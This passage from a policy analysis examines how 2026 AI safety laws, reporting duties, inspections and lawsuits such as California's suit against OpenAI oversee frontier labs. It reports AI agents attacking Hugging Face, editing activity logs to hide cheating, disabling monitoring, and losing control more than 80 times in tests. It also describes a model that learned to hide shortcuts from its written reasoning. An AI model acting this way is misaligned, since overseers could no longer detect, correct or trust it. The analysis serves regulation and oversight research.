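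Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office's formal requests to the two companies cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month. The Office knew what to ask about partly because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and made it public. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's computers, the Office might have heard nothing.

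### Registration, continuous reporting and inspectors

Some proposed remedies rely mostly on companies to carry them out. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, proposed that labs extend their safety frameworks to cover internal use of their models. Labs would check a model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own goals, and set rules on who may use it and for what. They would also share important facts with selected outsiders, including governments. These controls are sensible, but a government relying on them would know only what the lab had noticed and decided to share.

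New York could improve oversight with little burden by extending its registration scheme from companies to their internal models. Each model's entry could list its training compute, the date staff began using it and whether it can change code or launch training runs. Rivals would learn little from these facts except some information about timing. In 2026, officials could have learned from such a register that OpenAI's internal model existed, but not what its agents were doing.

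The lab would also need to know when to register a model. Kwon and Casper suggest a test based on what the model does, such as whether the lab relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive systems. This test would target the right models, but officials would struggle to check whether a model meets it. The alternative is to require registration once the total computing power used to run the model passes a fixed threshold. That would be easier to verify, but it could include a harmless model that staff use constantly and miss a dangerous one they use sparingly.

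Continuous reporting would work better for models that change every week. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Arnold and Llerena would let a company send a brief notice first and a full account once it has the problem under control. They would also let it combine minor incidents into anonymous totals. Such a log might have recorded what OpenAI's team saw in late May, weeks before the attack.

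Officials who received a lab's monitoring records would have to read them. Suppose the lab's agents take five million actions a day and its monitors flag one in 10,000. That makes 500 flags a day, or about 45,000 a quarter. Each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would have 1,250 flags to read every quarter from this one lab. They would have to sample the flags or let the company choose the important ones, in which case they would again see only what the company selected.

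Inspectors can ask follow-up questions when an answer surprises them, which a form doesn't allow. The six-day investigation at OpenAI suggests that a small team can learn a lot quickly if it has the transcripts and can talk to staff. An inspector with legal powers could also have insisted on seeing the records from May. Embedded evaluators already do some of this work, but only at companies that have invited them.

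Labs have good reasons to worry about inspection. Their methods are valuable trade secrets, and an internal model may be a better target for spies than any model on sale. Sending records to a government also creates another copy that could be stolen. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear power and medicine have found ways to let regulators check confidential information without publishing it. Inspectors could read a lab's weights and detailed logs on its premises, much as Illinois lets developers require their auditors to do. Only the register and short findings would need to leave the building.

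Too much secrecy can also make the information useless. California must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for limiting what a state may share from these assessments, because federal agencies are better placed to act on national security threats. A law could let states share the reports with federal agencies while keeping them from the public and rival companies.

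Inspectors would also need records that the models cannot change. During the July attack, agents altered some of the activity logs they could reach to try to hide their cheating. Greenblatt writes that the investigators did not see them succeed in editing the original source of the transcripts. A law that requires logs should also require the lab to store them where its agents cannot write to them.

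## Do legal duties change research or only paperwork?

A law can improve a lab's records without improving its research. A company could write a longer framework, file every report on time and still run exactly the deception tests it had already planned. There is little evidence yet on whether this is happening, because the EU's duties have applied only since August 2025 and SB 53 only since January 2026.

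Commentators expected different things from California's SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* predicted that yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports would create "a continuous feedback loop" between labs and officials. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), published ten days after SB 53 took effect, concluded that the law gives the public only a "disclosure of intentions" and that controlling catastrophic risk would require verified compliance.

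### Frameworks before and after the laws

Legal duties explain little of why safety frameworks exist, since twelve companies already had one by March 2025. The laws may have affected what the frameworks contain, and Google DeepMind's is the likeliest example. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation and expanded its coverage of misalignment and internal use. Google had recently signed the EU's Code, which requires signatories to assess four risks, including manipulation and loss of control. The overlap suggests that the Code influenced the changes, though Google might have made them anyway. By contrast, xAI dropped its draft's capability thresholds from the final framework it issued in August 2025, the month the EU duties began.

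In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Separating the two is reasonable because it lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them. But the Attorney General can then enforce only the promises in the compliance framework, which lawyers have good reason to keep modest. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from the voluntary policy its promise to pause even if other companies did not. Even if that promise had been in the binding framework, SB 53 would have let Anthropic remove it by publishing the change and a justification.

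The Future of Life Institute's scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind barely changed between December 2025 and July 2026, although SB 53 took effect in between. But the law had been in force for only about six months, which is little time to have an effect, and the scores also cover many things the law doesn't address.

Much of the vagueness remains. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has yet to make, and they expect these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. If officials accept thin frameworks in the first two years, companies will have little reason to write more detailed ones after that.

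SB 53 may have had more effect on internal procedures, which outsiders rarely see. A guide in the National Law Review advises companies to set up a process for alerting senior staff to incidents, because the reporting deadlines are so short. That would be a real change in conduct. But the law had been in force for almost five months when a team at OpenAI noticed its agents' message board in late May, and the leaders who handled the outage in July still didn't know about the message board.

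### What the public now learns

In October 2026 Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which describes a mistake in a training run. When penalizing a model for taking shortcuts, staff accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

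This is useful to anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning, and it's also a warning to regulators. If a law had required Google to report how many shortcuts the model openly discussed, the figures would have improved greatly just as the model became harder to monitor.

No law seems to have required Google to publish the mistake. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, but the summary need not mention a fault in one training run. The EU's Code might require some of the same information, but in a confidential report to the AI Office. Google had its own reason to publish the mistake, which it used to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

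Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also went beyond what the law required it to tell the public. California receives summaries of internal risk assessments but keeps them confidential. Readers learned how close Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was to a doubling only because the company had also chosen to let METR see the estimate. The law could still make such reports harder to abandon, because a company that promises them in its binding framework must keep publishing them or publicly explain why it has stopped.

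During an investigation, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. SB 53's incident reports were unlikely to reveal that number, because most losses of control during a test hurt nobody.

| Information | Why it came out |
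|---|---|
| Google's training mistake | Apparently Google's choice |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Apparently Anthropic's choice |
| OpenAI's finding that internal agents could disable monitoring | Apparently OpenAI's choice |
| OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-5.3-Codex model | SB 53 required a report, though OpenAI already published system cards |
| OpenAI's incident report to the EU's AI Office | The EU's AI Act |
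| More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI | The attorney general's investigation |

### Two complaints under SB 53

The first dispute over a binding framework came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with high cyber risk, against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

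OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the model's safety report, where it had explained what it meant. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

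OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to do serious damage by itself. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow it. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

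The dispute is over who decides what an unclear promise means. If a company can settle the meaning in the report it publishes with the model, the promise hardly restrains the company. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. Companies would then write more precisely, though some would probably also promise less.

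The Midas Project made a second complaint in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. It alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint should be easier to resolve, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

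The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the February case "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's largest enforcement action so far relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

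The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, and California governments have used the doctrine against makers of lead paint. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had already decided the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 could still matter in a case like this because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws.

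Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of misleading people by assuring them that it tested models under constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them, and of endangering the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

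He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. The demand for more information extended beyond California. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states joined the coalition.

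OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said it had dealt constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with Bonta's description of the subpoenas. No court has examined either account yet.

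Pusateri is right that OpenAI was not alone. The Platkin LLP complaint, from the nonprofits' separate suit against five developers, lists incidents at other companies, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. But OpenAI may still be at fault even if its rivals are too. METR testified to Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If a judge found such methods inadequate at OpenAI, other labs would have good reason to change theirs.

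Bonta also has a better chance than the nonprofits of getting a ruling on the merits, because the attorney general, unlike a private plaintiff, can sue without having lost anything. His request is more practical too, since a judge may find it easier to order better monitoring of tests than to stop five companies from developing new models.

### Fines and revenue

Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* cites failing to publish or update a framework as an example of a violation that could cost up to $1 million. Fortune reported in December 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, which is roughly $1 million every ten minutes.

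| Law | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI needs to take in that sum |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | About 10 minutes, then 32 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, if above €15 million | About 11 days |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Under 2 seconds |

The last row is misleading on its own, because courts have sometimes counted one misleading statement as a separate violation for each consumer it reached. If a court did that for 400,000 customers and imposed the maximum penalty for each violation, the total would be $1 billion.

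A fine under SB 53 is also small compared with what a company could earn by releasing a model sooner. If skipping a promised test let OpenAI release a model a week early, and that raised the week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $9.6 million, nearly ten times the maximum fine for one violation. The fine alone would not deter it, though bad publicity, angry staff and the risk of a larger lawsuit may well do so.

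Drug research shows how disclosure duties can fall short when enforcement is weak. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted 41% on time and 64% at any point, and the government had fined nobody. The law may have done some good, since some sponsors might have posted nothing without it. Still, more than a third of the results were missing, in an industry with a much older and larger regulator than any that AI companies face.

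The EU can impose heavier fines, but by early December 2026 it had reported none against a developer under these rules.

### The incentive not to look

Bonta uses OpenAI's own safety research against it. According to Boone, Bonta cites the company's early October report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both reports help him argue that the danger is real and that OpenAI knows about it. A cautious lawyer at another lab might conclude that it is safer not to do such research.

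A lab that cared only about money could decide not to test for faults it would have to report. Suppose a test for hidden sabotage costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious fault. If it finds one, reporting the fault, delaying the release and fighting lawsuits will cost the lab $100 million, so the expected cost of testing is $22 million. If the lab doesn't test, a fault that exists has a 10% chance of causing an incident that costs the lab $500 million, so the expected cost is only $10 million. If the same incident cost the public $5 billion, the expected public loss from skipping the test would be $100 million.

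AI companies may not behave this way. OpenAI released its October findings while it was under formal investigation and the November report just before the suit. The big labs also need this research to build products that work, since customers don't want agents that cheat. After the Hugging Face attack, companies searched for earlier incidents and found them. The Platkin LLP complaint describes reports of investigations into dozens of incidents, then hundreds, then thousands.

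What OpenAI gave the state is more worrying, if Bonta's account is right. A company may keep looking for faults and publish the results it chooses, while its lawyers withhold the rest from investigators. Officials would then see the published research but not the full list of failures.

General Motors is a well-documented example of legal risk affecting what people write down. In 2014 American regulators fined the company $35 million for failing to report a deadly ignition-switch fault promptly. The settlement made public a 2008 company presentation that advised employees to write "issue" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". This doesn't prove that engineers tested less, but an investigator searching the files for defects would have found fewer of them. An AI lab could just as easily obscure its records by describing deception as "unexpected output".

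### Remedies

Legislators could make it more expensive for labs not to look for risks. In the example above, a penalty of more than $12 million for skipping the test would make testing the cheaper choice, while SB 53's maximum of $1 million would not. The law would also have to require the test, or at least some minimum of testing. Otherwise, as Arnold and Llerena warned, a duty that begins only after a company has assessed a risk rewards the company for not assessing it. Courts can help by considering what a careful lab would have discovered as well as what the lab in question knew.

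Another option is to make finding a fault less expensive. If confidential reporting and legal protection cut that cost from $100 million to $30 million, the expected cost of testing would fall to $8 million, less than the cost of staying ignorant. Aviation has done something similar since 1976. NASA collects reports of mistakes from pilots and others and removes their names. Its role matters because it can't punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes.

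A confidential reporting scheme for AI could protect a lab that finds a fault through honest research, reports it quickly and contains the model, but it should not protect a lab that releases the model anyway. Keeping reports confidential would also prevent other labs and independent researchers from learning from them. An agency could publish anonymous summaries, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which company each one describes.

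Protection for research needs careful wording because good safety tests can look reckless. Bonta criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments and training. Testers often have to do this, since they learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every request. OpenAI's clearer failure was to run such models in an environment they could escape. If courts treated removing safeguards as negligent in itself, labs might test only the public version of a model, with its safeguards in place, and miss its most dangerous abilities. A rule about containment would avoid that. SB 53 already has a narrow protection for research, an exemption for deception by a model during tests designed to provoke it.

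### Telling safer models from weaker searches

Counting incident reports won't show whether these duties work. If a lab reports 60 incidents one year and 30 the next, its models may have become safer, or its staff may have searched less carefully.

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by comparing two separate samples, and the same method would work here. Suppose the lab and an independent evaluator separately search the same agent logs. The lab finds 60 incidents and the evaluator finds 50, of which 40 are on both lists. The lab found 80% of the evaluator's incidents, so its own 60 imply a total of about 75. The next year, the lab finds 30 and the evaluator again finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The estimated total is still 75, but the lab now finds only 40% of them, so its count fell because its search got worse, not because the models got safer.

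The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If a model hides some incidents so well that neither team can find them, both estimates will be too low. Evaluators could check for this by having the lab plant a few known faults in the logs without telling either team where they are.

Researchers could compare labs before and after the state laws take effect, but only if someone starts measuring soon. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin a year later. Evaluators who already work inside labs could record how many incidents staff find, how many tests they run and how often a bad result delays a release. Repeating those measurements after each law takes effect would show whether anything besides the documents had changed. Researchers would also need figures from developers the laws don't cover, because models and monitoring tools are improving everywhere.
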